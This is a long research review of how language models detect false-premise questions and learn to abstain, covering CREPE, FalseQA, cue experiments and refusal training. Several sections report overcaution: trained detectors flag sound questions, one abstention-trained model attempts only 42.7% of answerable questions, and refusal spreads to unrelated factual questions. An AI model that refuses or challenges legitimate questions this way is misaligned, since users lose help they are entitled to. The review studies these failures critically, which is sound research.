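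*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* drew 500 false-premise and 500 sound questions from this test set, none longer than 300 characters. The bag-of-words AUROC was 0.59. The paper gives no margin of error for this score or for the 0.87 on SelfAware. If it tested on half of each sample, a standard formula gives margins of about 0.05 for CREPE and 0.06 for SelfAware. With margins that size, the difference between the datasets is far too large to be sampling error, and CREPE's 0.59 is probably a little above chance.

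A stronger classifier may score above the paper's "surface bound" of 0.59 using the same words. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, on 3,462 CREPE questions and scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It reached 66.9 on the test set with the question alone, compared with 47.8 for random labels. A system that also retrieved Wikipedia passages reached 66.3, or 67.1 with extra training questions labelled by another model. RoBERTa reached 75.6 with the question and the upvoted comment.

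Yu and colleagues attribute the question-only score to bias in the distribution of questions. RoBERTa's general knowledge could also explain some of it, as Qwen's could on TruthfulQA. The retrieval result does not help to choose between these explanations, because the retrieved passages were often useless. Yu and colleagues traced 86% of the missed false premises to poor retrieval. People who searched the web but could not see the comment scored 70.9 on a smaller set of questions, only four points above a classifier that could not look anything up. But 43% of the people's errors came from cases where the label was open to dispute, so their score reflects the labels as much as the difficulty of finding facts.

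### Predicting another model's mistakes

Seo and colleagues developed a text-only baseline for a related task, which is to predict whether a language model will answer a factual question correctly. The questions are ordinary ones, and the label records the model's mistakes. Whether a premise is false does not enter into it. The method is still useful here because it separates the effects of topic and question type. They call the result the Approximate Question-side Effect, and obtain it in four steps:

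1. They ask Llama-3-8B every question in a dataset and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They give the same questions to sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which turns each question into a list of numbers summarising its meaning.
3. They train a small classifier to predict Llama's marks from sBERT's numbers.
4. They score this classifier on new questions.

The classifier has no access to Llama, and sBERT is too small to store many facts. A good score therefore suggests that the classifier has learned which kinds of question Llama tends to get wrong. If Llama is weak on history, for example, the classifier can predict errors by recognising history questions.

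The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. The highest score, 0.826, was on ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts in 31 domains. When Seo and colleagues trained the classifier on 15 of the domains and tested it on the other 16, the AUROC fell to 0.576. When the target model was Llama-3-70B, it fell from 0.860 to 0.533. Most of what the classifier learned was specific to its training domains.

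ParaRel's domains may differ in question template as well as topic. Seo and colleagues give the example "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?", for which ParaRel accepts only "physics", although Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine. Llama can therefore answer correctly and still be marked wrong, and a classifier can learn to predict failure for every question about someone's field of work. If ParaRel's domains are relations such as field of work, each with its own prompt patterns, then separating the domains also separates the templates, and the fall to 0.576 measures the combined effect of changing both.

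Question type has a less consistent effect. In Mintaka, a dataset of trivia questions, Llama-3-8B answered 72.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40.1% of those with numerical answers. Dropping both types lowered the AUROC from 0.667 to 0.641, and separating the topics as well lowered it to 0.616. The effect was larger in HotpotQA, where some questions ask for a yes or no or a choice between two named options. Removing those questions lowered the AUROC to 0.554 from either 0.701 or 0.684, since the paper gives both figures for the full dataset.

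After the same change, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 68.6%, in the comparison that starts at 0.684, to 76.0%. The remaining questions were harder for Llama, so a classifier could have scored 70.9% by always predicting that Llama's answer was wrong.

### Can the two scores be subtracted?

Seo and colleagues also trained a classifier on Llama's internal activations. They subtracted the sBERT score from this classifier's score and treated the difference as Llama's awareness of its own knowledge. This assumes that the score from combining both sources of information is roughly the sum of their separate scores. That assumption cannot hold as stated for AUROC, because guessing scores 0.5, so two useless signals would add up to a perfect 1.0.

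The assumption still fails if AUROC is measured from 0.5, the score for guessing. Suppose a question's topic predicts Llama's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.80, and an independent signal of Llama's knowledge also reaches 0.80. If both signals are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, the best combination of the two reaches about 0.88. Subtracting the topic's score leaves only 0.08 for Llama's knowledge, although that signal alone is 0.30 better than guessing.

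The score that remains after subtracting the baseline is hard to interpret. On ParaRel, the activations scored 0.888 when training and test questions shared domains, which leaves 0.06 after subtraction. When the domains were separate, they scored only 0.703, but the remainder rose to 0.13. Seo and colleagues conclude that the classifier makes more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are weaker. That may be right, but the remainder could also grow because a weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement. In one comparison of accuracy on HotpotQA, a classifier with both Llama's activations and its confidence scored 0.6 points below the sBERT classifier, so subtraction would give a negative amount of awareness, which makes no sense.

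The difference between a probe's score and a text-only baseline estimates only how much the activations add to that particular baseline on that particular dataset. For premise detection, this is a reason to report both scores and to be careful about comparing the difference across datasets whose baselines differ.

### Openings, wording and topic

None of these results isolates the opening words of false-premise questions. The phrase "which of the following" was a cue to unanswerable search queries, and the first word of yes-or-no questions in Mintaka and HotpotQA often reveals their type, but the labels in those studies marked missing or wrong answers rather than false premises. In CREPE, two of Yu and colleagues' ten printed examples of false-premise questions contain "how come". One is how come people in saunas don't get badly burned if steam has to be at 100 degrees. People may well use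 that phrase when a mistaken belief has led them to expect something else. Ten examples are too few to establish this, but it could be tested by counting how many "how come" questions have false premises. A quarter of CREPE's test questions do, so 40 out of 100 "how come" questions would be more than three standard errors above the overall rate.

The most direct measurement of how much the wording as a whole gives away is the bag-of-words score of 0.59 on CREPE, because the labels concern false premises and the classifier starts with no knowledge of the world. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* does not list the words the classifier weighted most heavily, so the score can't be divided among openings, topic words and names. RoBERTa's 66.9 can't be divided either, and it may also reflect what RoBERTa already knew. Training one classifier on the first two or three words of each question and another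 on the rest would be a simple way to separate the effect of openings from that of later words.

The large effect of topic on ParaRel concerns a model's mistakes and may include the effect of templates. For false premises, the closest thing to a measurement of topic is another of Yu and colleagues' baselines, which copies the label of the most similar training question. It scored 54.1 macro-F1 on CREPE's test set, compared with 47.8 for random labels, so questions about similar things share a label only slightly more often than chance. But a single neighbour is a noisy predictor, and with 3,462 training questions spread across every subject people bring to the forum, the nearest one may not be very similar.

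## Training on matched pairs: the FalseQA experiments

CREPE's forum questions are natural but do not come in pairs. For FalseQA, Hu and colleagues had paid writers invent every false-premise question and write a matched partner for it. They did not collect questions from ordinary text because false-premise questions are rare there, and because a premise that fooled the person asking may fool other people too. They wanted premises that almost anyone would reject, so that a lack of expert knowledge could not explain a model's failures.

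### How the writers made the pairs

Hu and colleagues first came up with 29 false-premise questions and sorted them into eight types of error. They gave these questions to twenty writers as a guide. The shares below are for the finished dataset and leave out the 1% of questions that fit none of the types.

| Error type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 23.2% | "How long has the Sun been transparent?" |
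| Action | 19.7% | "How far can a fish walk on the street?" |
| Scope | 19.6% | "What causes Oda Nobunaga's death in the Odyssey?" |
| Entity | 11.3% | "What's the most common color of human's wings?" |
| Event | 8.3% | "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" |
| Logic | 6.7% | "How to sit down while walking?" |
| Causality | 5.6% | "Why the more water you drink, the more thirsty you are?" |
| Index | 4.6% | "What is the 50th largest province in China?" |

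The writers also had to spread their questions over six formats: descriptive, factual, yes-or-no, hypothetical, requests for a list, and choices between options. No error type or format was supposed to exceed 30%, which limited how much any one pattern could dominate.

Writers received source words, such as "tennis", with a short sentence about each, and could skip any word that gave them no ideas. They wrote a question with an obvious false premise, then a second version that changed as little as possible to make the premise true. Hu and colleagues added this second step because writers easily fall into a fixed style, and a model could learn the style instead of the task. The writers also explained what was wrong with each false premise and answered each true-premise question.

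This produced 2,365 pairs, which Hu and colleagues divided at random into 1,187 for training, 491 for validation and 687 for testing. Both members of a pair went into the same set, but similar pairs could end up in different sets. The guide given to the writers included "How far a fish can walk?", which is nearly identical to the table's example of an action error. If several writers imitated the guide this closely, the test set contains near-copies of training questions.

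### How small the edits were

Of the two sample pairs in the paper's table, only one has a minimal edit, which changed "List a software that is developed by Edison" to "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". "Bill Gates" appears near "software" far more often than "Edison" does. A detector that relied on this association would classify both questions correctly without checking who developed what, but it would probably miss the false premise in "List an Apple computer that is developed by Bill Gates".

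In the other pair, "What was the place where the tennis match was launched in the 1200s?" became "What was the place where the French Open was held in 2021?" The edit changed the event, the verb and the date, and each change leaves a possible cue. "Launched" is an odd verb for a match, and the French Open is a specific, well-documented event. The date may be the most useful cue, because another test question asks what the camera was made of in 1350. A detector that only flagged medieval dates would catch both false premises. The tennis label is also disputable. The writer justified it by saying that modern tennis had not been invented in the 12th century, but the 1200s are the 13th century, and the question does not say "modern".

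Two pairs cannot show how common such loose edits are. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026; a different Hu) reused the 687 test pairs and checked whether question length predicted the label. Length alone separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.526, which is less than two standard errors above guessing for a sample of this size, so it provides almost no information about the label. They also found that "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" appeared twice, once with each label. Du and Hu corrected missing question marks and stray spaces in some questions. Before the correction, a missing question mark could have been a cue if it was more common with one label.

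### What the trained classifiers achieved

Hu and colleagues trained three families of language model to classify the questions. OPT models are similar in design to GPT-3, T5 models are an older design from Google, and MACAW models are T5 models with further training in question answering. The recall and accuracy below are averages over three training runs. The other two columns can be calculated from them because the test has equal numbers of false-premise and true-premise questions.

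| Model | Recall | False-challenge rate | Accuracy | Possible range of pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 64.8% | 34.6% | 65.1% | 30–65% |
| OPT-1.3B | 67.4% | 25.0% | 71.2% | 42–67% |
| OPT-2.7B | 69.2% | 21.8% | 73.7% | 47–69% |
| T5-Large | 72.8% | 22.0% | 75.4% | 51–73% |
| T5-3B | 80.6% | 16.0% | 82.3% | 65–81% |
| T5-11B | 86.5% | 18.5% | 84.0% | 68–82% |
| MACAW-Large | 75.0% | 21.6% | 76.7% | 53–75% |
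| MACAW-3B | 79.9% | 14.7% | 82.6% | 65–80% |
| MACAW-11B | 86.0% | 12.8% | 86.6% | 73–86% |

Hu and colleagues did not report pair accuracy, but its possible range can be calculated from their other figures. MACAW-11B misjudged 14.0% of the false-premise questions and 12.8% of the true-premise ones. It got both questions right in at least 73.2% of pairs, if no pair contained two errors, and at most 86.0%, if the errors fell in the same pairs as often as possible. Even the lowest possible figure for OPT-350M is above 25%, the ceiling for a detector that uses only what the two questions share. All nine models must therefore have responded to the words that the writers changed.

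Larger models did better within every family. Accuracy also rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training pairs doubled. With 256 pairs, OPT-2.7B, MACAW-3B and MACAW-11B all exceeded 70% accuracy.

In another experiment, the models gave a verdict and then an explanation or an answer. The verdict is only a few words long, so Hu and colleagues gave it extra weight in training. MACAW-11B's accuracy was 64.1% with 32 pairs, 79.2% with 256 and 87.1% with all 1,187. OPT-2.7B's accuracy with the same numbers of pairs was 56.3%, 67.8% and 75.3%. The results with 32 pairs are unstable, since MACAW-11B's recall had a standard deviation of about 20 points across the three runs.

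Index errors were generally the hardest type to classify, and errors of logic and causality were easy. An index error cannot be recognised from its wording, because "What is the 50th largest province in China?" becomes a sound question if "50th" is changed to "5th". The model has to know roughly how many provinces there are. The wording of a logical error is often contradictory, as in sitting down while walking. Models could produce this pattern by relying on words that clash, or by checking premises but lacking some of the facts. The test has only about 30 index pairs, so the result for that type is imprecise. Questions that asked for a choice between options were a hard format, and factual questions were an easy one.

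### Prompting without training

Hu and colleagues also tested larger models by prompting them to begin with "tricky question" if the question was nonsense or trickery, or had no clear answer, and otherwise with "true question". With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, had the 98.5% recall and 53.2% accuracy given earlier.

These figures imply that text-davinci-002 passed 7.9% of the sound questions (2 × 53.2 − 98.5). The resulting false-challenge rate of about 92% is an upper limit, because replies with neither verdict probably counted as errors. OPT-66B scored 25.8% on the same test, well below the 50% it would have scored by giving the same verdict every time, and missing verdicts are the most likely reason. Even if text-davinci-002's false-challenge rate was lower than 92%, its pair accuracy was at most 7.9%, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin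 for each question.

Two example pairs in the prompt raised its accuracy to 75.2% and lowered its recall to 87.9%. The drop in recall is misleading on its own because the model's false-challenge rate also fell, to at most 37.5%. Examples did not help every model this way. With four pairs, Jurassic-1, a model of about GPT-3's size from AI21 Labs, had a recall of 94.7% but an accuracy of only 53.1%.

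### What happened to ordinary questions

A premise detector for general use must also avoid flagging ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues tested this on ARC-DA, a collection of science questions, using the models trained to give a verdict and then a reply. Before this training, MACAW-11B and OPT-2.7B challenged almost none of the ARC-DA questions. Afterwards, they flagged between 12.6% and 33.2% of them.

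Hu and colleagues reduced the problem with data replay, which mixes examples of an earlier task into training so that the model does not forget it. After each batch of FalseQA questions, the model received a batch from ARC-DA. The table compares false-challenge rates on ARC-DA with those on FalseQA's true-premise questions. The FalseQA rates are again calculated from recall and accuracy.

| Model and FalseQA pairs used | ARC-DA questions replayed | ARC-DA flagged, without → with replay | FalseQA true-premise questions flagged, without → with replay |
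|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW-11B, 256 | 20 | 23.9% → 1.8% | 22.9% → 16.3% |
| MACAW-11B, 1,187 | 80 | 12.6% → 1.4% | 14.6% → 12.2% |
| OPT-2.7B, 256 | 32 | 19.9% → 1.8% | 26.9% → 28.2% |
| OPT-2.7B, 1,187 | 96 | 33.2% → 3.5% | 25.3% → 26.8% |

Replay almost eliminated false challenges on ARC-DA but made little difference to those on FalseQA, although the two rates were fairly similar without replay. This suggests that the models learned to recognise ARC-DA questions. Every ARC-DA question in training had the verdict "true question", so the collection's style was a perfect cue, and as few as 20 examples were enough for the models to learn it. If replay had instead made the models better at checking premises, or more reluctant to flag anything, both rates should have fallen substantially.

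Replay also restored much of the quality of MACAW-11B's answers. On ARC-DA, its F1 score, which here measures overlap with the reference answers, fell from 55.0 to 32.3 after training on all the pairs, and replay raised it to 49.1. But Hu and colleagues drew the replayed questions and the test questions from the same collection, so the model's 1.4% false-challenge rate may not hold for search queries or questions to a chatbot. Ordinary questions from a third source would have tested this.

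After replay, MACAW-11B still flagged six ARC-DA questions in all three runs. Hu and colleagues suggest that people might object to these questions too. That is reasonable for the one about how a mouse's skin cell is similar to an amoeba, but not for "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?" The model's explanation was that the fourth planet is the Moon. The writers' guide contained a question about the eighth day of the week, and the model may have learned to flag questions that ask for the nth item in a list.

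Newer models trained to abstain have a similar problem on a task other than premise detection. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that tests abstention when a model can draw on retrieved text, compared such models with the same models before that training. A method called Trust-Align raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the trained model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. It was about as accurate as before on those it attempted.

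### Activated knowledge or a learned cue

Hu and colleagues believe that the models already had the knowledge to reject most of the false premises, and that training activated it. On this view, false-premise questions are too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn to use that knowledge when answering them, and a few hundred examples teach it to do so.

Their first evidence came from asking models that had not been trained on FalseQA about the premises directly. OPT-175B, for example, said that tigers do not lay eggs, yet answered "Yes" when asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. The paper shows five models' replies to five such direct questions, and by a generous count, 21 of the 25 contradict the false premise. Three of the exceptions came from Bloom, OPT and Jurassic-1, which said that Edison developed software. The fourth came from MACAW, which said that tigers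 lay eggs. After training on FalseQA, MACAW denied this even when asked directly. In that case, training did more than activate a fact that the model could already state. It may have made the model more inclined to deny things in general.

The results with two example pairs fit the activation view better. Four questions in a prompt cannot teach text-davinci-002 much about animals, history or the writers' habits, so its 75.2% accuracy must come mostly from what it had already learned. But it could have learned which words usually occur together, as well as facts. Hu and colleagues say that false premises of this kind rarely appear in natural text. A model could therefore reject a question because its combination of words is improbable, and a few examples might be enough to get it to use that cue.

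The effect of model size doesn't settle the matter either. A crude cue, such as a medieval date, should be almost as easy for OPT-350M to learn as for MACAW-11B, so the 21.5-point gap between them suggests that crude cues don't explain most of the larger model's success. But a larger model has probably learned both more facts and subtler word associations.

The explanations offer more specific evidence. The paper prints MACAW-11B's replies to ten randomly chosen false-premise questions. The model flagged nine, and most of its explanations identified the error, such as that clocks have no ears. A detector that had learned only to flag odd wording would have no particular basis for identifying these errors. However, the model gives its verdict first, so the explanation may be a justification produced afterwards. It correctly flagged a question about whether a spider's shell helps it breathe,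 but explained that the shell does not help, which still assumes that the spider has a shell.

MACAW-11B's accuracy rose by about 8 points between 256 and 1,187 pairs. This suggests that the examples did more than activate existing knowledge, because otherwise accuracy might have leveled off after a few hundred pairs. The model may have learned more about what counts as a false premise, which would be legitimate, or more about how these twenty people write.

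FalseQA is poorly suited to testing whether a model checks premises or relies on word association, because its writers had to make the false premises obvious. For example, a model using either method would reject a question that assumes tigers lay eggs.

### Missing controls and later use

Hu and colleagues expected the matched pairs to discourage shortcuts, but they never trained a model without matched pairs. A direct test would be to train one model on the 1,187 pairs and another on the same false-premise questions plus 1,187 unrelated sound questions, then compare the two on the test pairs. If the second model did as well, the matching would have contributed little.

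The FalseQA experiments also did not include a text-only baseline. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same pairs would take little compute and would show whether words such as "Edison" or "1350" tend to appear in false-premise questions throughout the dataset.

The FalseQA experiments also didn't hold out any writers. Twenty people wrote the 2,365 pairs, an average of 118 each, so a random split almost certainly puts pairs by the same person in both the training and test sets. Training on fifteen writers and testing on the other five would show how much of the 86.6% depends on writers' habits learned in training.

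Later studies that reused FalseQA had other aims and do not fill these gaps. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* used all 4,730 questions, including the true-premise partners, but combined them with two other datasets. Across all three, a 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. Because the other two datasets concern invented things, these figures do not show how GPT-4 performed on FalseQA alone.

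Kirichenko and colleagues included FalseQA in AbstentionBench and tested models such as GPT-4o and o1. They found that models still struggled with false premises, but that finding covers FalseQA together with several other datasets. They also reported that precision was close to 1 for most models on most of the datasets, so models seldom abstained when they should have answered. If this holds for FalseQA, those models err in the opposite direction from text-davinci-002.

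Newer models seem to find FalseQA's questions easy. Hu and colleagues noticed that the first version of ChatGPT, released as they were finishing their work, handled such questions satisfactorily, though they gave no score. *MultiHoax* (2025), a dataset of subtler false premises, also claims that recent models easily handle the kind that earlier models failed. None of these studies reports how models released in 2026 answer the FalseQA questions. A high score from such a model would also be hard to interpret, because the dataset has been public since 2023 and may be in its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues note, for example, that the Tülu models they tested had been trained on the training questions from CoCoNot, another dataset in their benchmark.

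## Training experiments that change how strongly a cue predicts the label

To measure how much a cue affects a model, an experimenter trains models that differ only in how strongly the cue correlates with the label in their training data. If the models' errors differ, the correlation caused the difference. Hu and colleagues did not vary the cues in FalseQA's training questions, so their results cannot show how much any cue affected their models.

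An experimenter could train premise detectors on questions about founders that open with either "When did" or "In which year did". In one training set, half of the questions with each opening would have false premises. In the others, the share would rise to 70%, 90% or 100% for "When did" and fall to 30%, 10% or 0% for "In which year did". All the detectors would then take the same test of matched pairs with both openings. A detector that checked premises would score about the same regardless of its training set, while one that relied on the opening would score lower as the correlation in its training set rose.

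The experiments closest to this design are on natural-language inference, unanswerable maths problems, and refusing questions about unknown people, so they apply to premise detection only by analogy. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) train a model directly on false premises, using questions about images, but they do not vary a cue.

### Surnames that predict facts about people

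Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a randomly assembled name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They then linked surnames to particular attribute values, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A probability, ρ, set the strength of the link. Each person got the value linked to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise got one drawn uniformly from all the possibilities. With 100 possible cities, for example, the surname would predict the right one 1% of the time at ρ = 0 and 90.1% of the time at ρ = 0.9.

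The models resembled GPT-2 and had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. They first trained on texts about 10,000 of the people, with 50 texts per person, and then on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of those people. The second stage also included questions about people who appeared in none of the texts, with "I don't know" as the answer. Unknown people's names followed the same distribution as everyone else's, so the models could not identify unknown people by their unusual names.

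Wang and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 known people, whose details they should have recalled, and 5,000 unknown people, about whom they should have refused to answer. As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about the known people and refused fewer questions about the unknown ones. Larger models showed the same decline. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

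The surname cue therefore made models answer when they should have refused. In a related test, the answers that models invented for unknown people matched the value linked to the surname more often as ρ rose. In more detailed tests on a mid-sized model, the cue also lowered accuracy on known people, almost entirely because the model wrongly said "I don't know". The model had become worse at telling known people from unknown ones. One possible reason is that a strong surname link suggests an answer for both groups, so having a candidate answer no longer indicates that the model knows the person.

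Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why confidence becomes a poor guide. In their simplified model, inputs are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, in a second 99% are −1, and in a third the two labels are equally likely. The average labels are therefore 0.98, −0.98 and 0. They study a form of regression that fits every training example exactly. Under technical assumptions that let it also generalise well, its predictions for new points approach those averages as the data grow. A rule that treats predictions near zero as ignorance would flag new points in the third region but miss those in the first two. Predictions in those two regions are good guesses based on the region, but they don't show whether a point was in the training data. Applying this argument to language models depends on a mathematical approximation for very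 wide neural networks, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

Training models to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the six attributes also did not raise the refusal rate for the others. This happened even at ρ = 0, so the surname cue was not responsible. A model trained to refuse questions about an unknown person's birth city had apparently learned a rule specific to birth cities. If premise detectors learn as narrowly, training them on false claims about founders would do little to help them detect false claims about dates.

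### A template tied to refusal

In false-premise data, the worry is usually that a cue correlates with the label "false premise" and so leads a detector to flag questions with true premises. An additional experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to this situation by using the question's template as the cue. In the refusal examples, questions about one attribute, such as profession, used a fixed template with a set probability and otherwise drew from all the templates. Questions about known people always drew from all the templates. Raising the probability therefore made the fixed template a stronger predictor of "I don't know".

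As the correlation rose, models again answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. If the test questions use all the templates, this is consistent with a model that refuses when it recognises the template and otherwise answers. Such a model would wrongly refuse some questions about known people and answer questions about unknown people when the wording was different. A premise detector that relied on the template in the same way would have a higher false-challenge rate on questions that fit the template and lower recall on the rest.

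The label in this experiment depends on whether the model has seen a person before, not on whether a premise is true. A model may detect familiarity directly from an internal signal, whereas rejecting "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" requires comparing two familiar names. The experiment therefore shows that a template can distort training to refuse, but the size of that distortion in premise detection remains unmeasured.

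### Weakening a cue with edited examples

Other experiments weaken a cue that a dataset already contains. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make minimal edits that changed an example's label. For natural-language inference, the workers revised only one of the two sentences at a time, which produced 6,664 new training pairs. A small neural network trained on the original second sentences alone classified 69% of pairs correctly. When trained on the second sentences of both the original and revised pairs, it did little better than guessing, because the revisions had removed most of the cue.

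Their results on film reviews show why the original examples should stay in the training data. A network trained on original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but 55.7% on revised reviews. One trained only on revised reviews scored 89.1% on revised reviews but 62.5% on originals. Training on both gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews.

Language models can now make such edits cheaply. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first measured how well the second sentence alone predicts the label in SNLI. ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Román Jaimes then searched for the word pairs that best predicted each label. "Nobody is", for example, appeared in 1,784 contradictions and in no example with another label.

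For examples containing these word pairs, gpt-5-mini rewrote the first sentence to change the label and left the second sentence unchanged. In one case, adding "inside" to a description of boys on a trampoline turned "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. Two language models had to approve each edit. In the resulting test pairs, "nobody is" appears with the original label half the time, so it no longer predicts which member of a pair has that label.

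| Training of ELECTRA-Small | Accuracy on original SNLI | Accuracy on edited pairs and their originals | Both members of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| SNLI, then the edited pairs | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| SNLI, then the edited pairs mixed with ordinary examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The mixture included a new sample of ordinary examples in each round of training and, like the data replay in the FalseQA experiments, preserved most of the model's earlier performance. A model given only the second sentence got no pairs right, which was inevitable because both members of each pair share that sentence.

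The rise from 63.5% to 81.0% is substantial, but gpt-5-mini wrote the edits for both training and testing, and they targeted many of the same word pairs, so the model may have learned some of gpt-5-mini's habits. A baseline given only the second sentence cannot reveal these habits, because the edits are all in the first. Training a classifier on the first sentences alone would be a better check. Román Jaimes also tested only on SNLI and his own edited pairs, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to text from other sources.

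Earlier studies that tested on other text were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets: 8,300 original and revised examples from the crowd workers' project, the 1,700 originals alone, and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested it on MNLI, which covers the same task with text from ten sources. Adding the revised examples to the 1,700 originals helped, but the resulting model did no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The set with revisions was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

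One test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. The model trained on edited data did worse on this test than either of the others, including the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction. Joshi and He later found that, among examples with a negation word in the second sentence, contradictions made up a larger share in the edited data than in the originals.

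Joshi and He also found that edited data helps under some conditions. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits became more varied. But edited examples lost their advantage over ordinary ones once there were more than about 2,000 of each. The advantage also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without. Narrow edits can also help. On BoolQ, training on edits that replaced a few words raised accuracy on edits to quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%.

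Models may generalise better when trained on less minimal edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. On most reviews from other sources, sentiment classifiers trained with these rewrites did better than those trained with crowd workers' edits. Training with the crowd workers' edits gave better results on test reviews that people had edited, perhaps because those reviews resembled the training data.

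These findings suggest training premise detectors on matched pairs with several kinds of edit, such as a changed founder, company, date or verb, and testing them on questions written by different editors. None of the studies shows how much this would help with false premises, where the correct label depends on facts that may be absent from the training questions.

Another remedy removes the cue altogether. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) replaced descriptions of events in causal and logical reasoning problems with random letters before training. This preserves the logic of a problem but would remove a premise about the world, so nobody could tell whether "When did A start B?" has a false premise. Researchers could still keep the names and randomise the wording around them.

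### Refusal learned from edited maths problems

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) studied models trained with rewards for correct answers to maths problems. This training made models refuse less often. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

To reverse the effect, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable through small edits. It removed a necessary fact, made a condition vague or contradictory, left out the object in question, or deleted the question itself. In one problem, "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" became "the set of some positive integers", so the answer depends on which integers those are. They replaced 10% of the training problems with edited ones and rewarded only "I don't know" as a correct reply to them. They reviewed a sample by hand and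 judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits successful, so some of the rewarded refusals were probably mistakes.

The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were edited.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited competition problems refused | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
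| SelfAware unanswerable questions refused | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| GSM8K (school maths) correct | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| AMC23 (competition maths) correct | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by a few points, but it fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The drop was larger when a larger share of the training problems was edited. With half of them edited, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. These scores do not show how much of the loss came from refusing sound problems rather than answering them wrongly.

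Refusal carried over to SelfAware's factual questions, and Song and colleagues conclude that the models had learned more than surface heuristics. The test cannot show this because it used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, as did the evaluation of Abstain-R1. A model that refused every question outside maths would score 100%, and that rule would also fit the training data, where every answerable question was a maths problem.

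Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's results make this explanation more plausible. After the 10% training, it still refused almost none of the unanswerable maths problems, yet its refusal rate on SelfAware more than doubled. Learning to recognise defective maths problems can hardly explain that increase. Adding the answerable half of SelfAware to the evaluation would show whether the larger models distinguish answerable from unanswerable factual questions or refuse both.

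The edited problems replaced their originals in the training set, so the models did not train on both versions of the same problem. Vague phrases such as "some positive integers" could have become cues to refuse. One could test for this by measuring how often the models refuse the unedited versions of the test problems.

### Training directly on false premises about images

Li and colleagues included true-premise questions from the same source as the false-premise ones. For each photograph, a large model that can process images identified a premise of a given type, such as the number of objects or their positions, and wrote a caption that included it. A text model then wrote a question that mentioned the premise in passing and asked about something else. It kept the premise for true-premise questions and replaced it with an incorrect one for false-premise questions. The dataset covers thirteen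 types of premise, from whether an object is present to common-sense knowledge.

The same models wrote both kinds of question about the same photographs, so a detector could not tell the questions apart by their source. But the questions may differ in more than the premise, and a substituted premise may be improbable whatever the photograph shows.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on worked examples and then with rewards for the correct answer, the required format and coherent reasoning. Precision, the share of flagged questions that really had false premises, rose from 84.0% to 86.2%. The share of passed questions that really had true premises rose from 70.9% to 74.9%. The paper's third measure, False Premise Coverage, rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. The figures are consistent with this measure being ordinary accuracy on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. In that case,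 recall (the share of false-premise questions flagged) rose from about 64% to 70%, while the false-challenge rate (the share of true-premise questions flagged) fell from about 12% to 11%, so the model did not improve simply by flagging more questions of both kinds.

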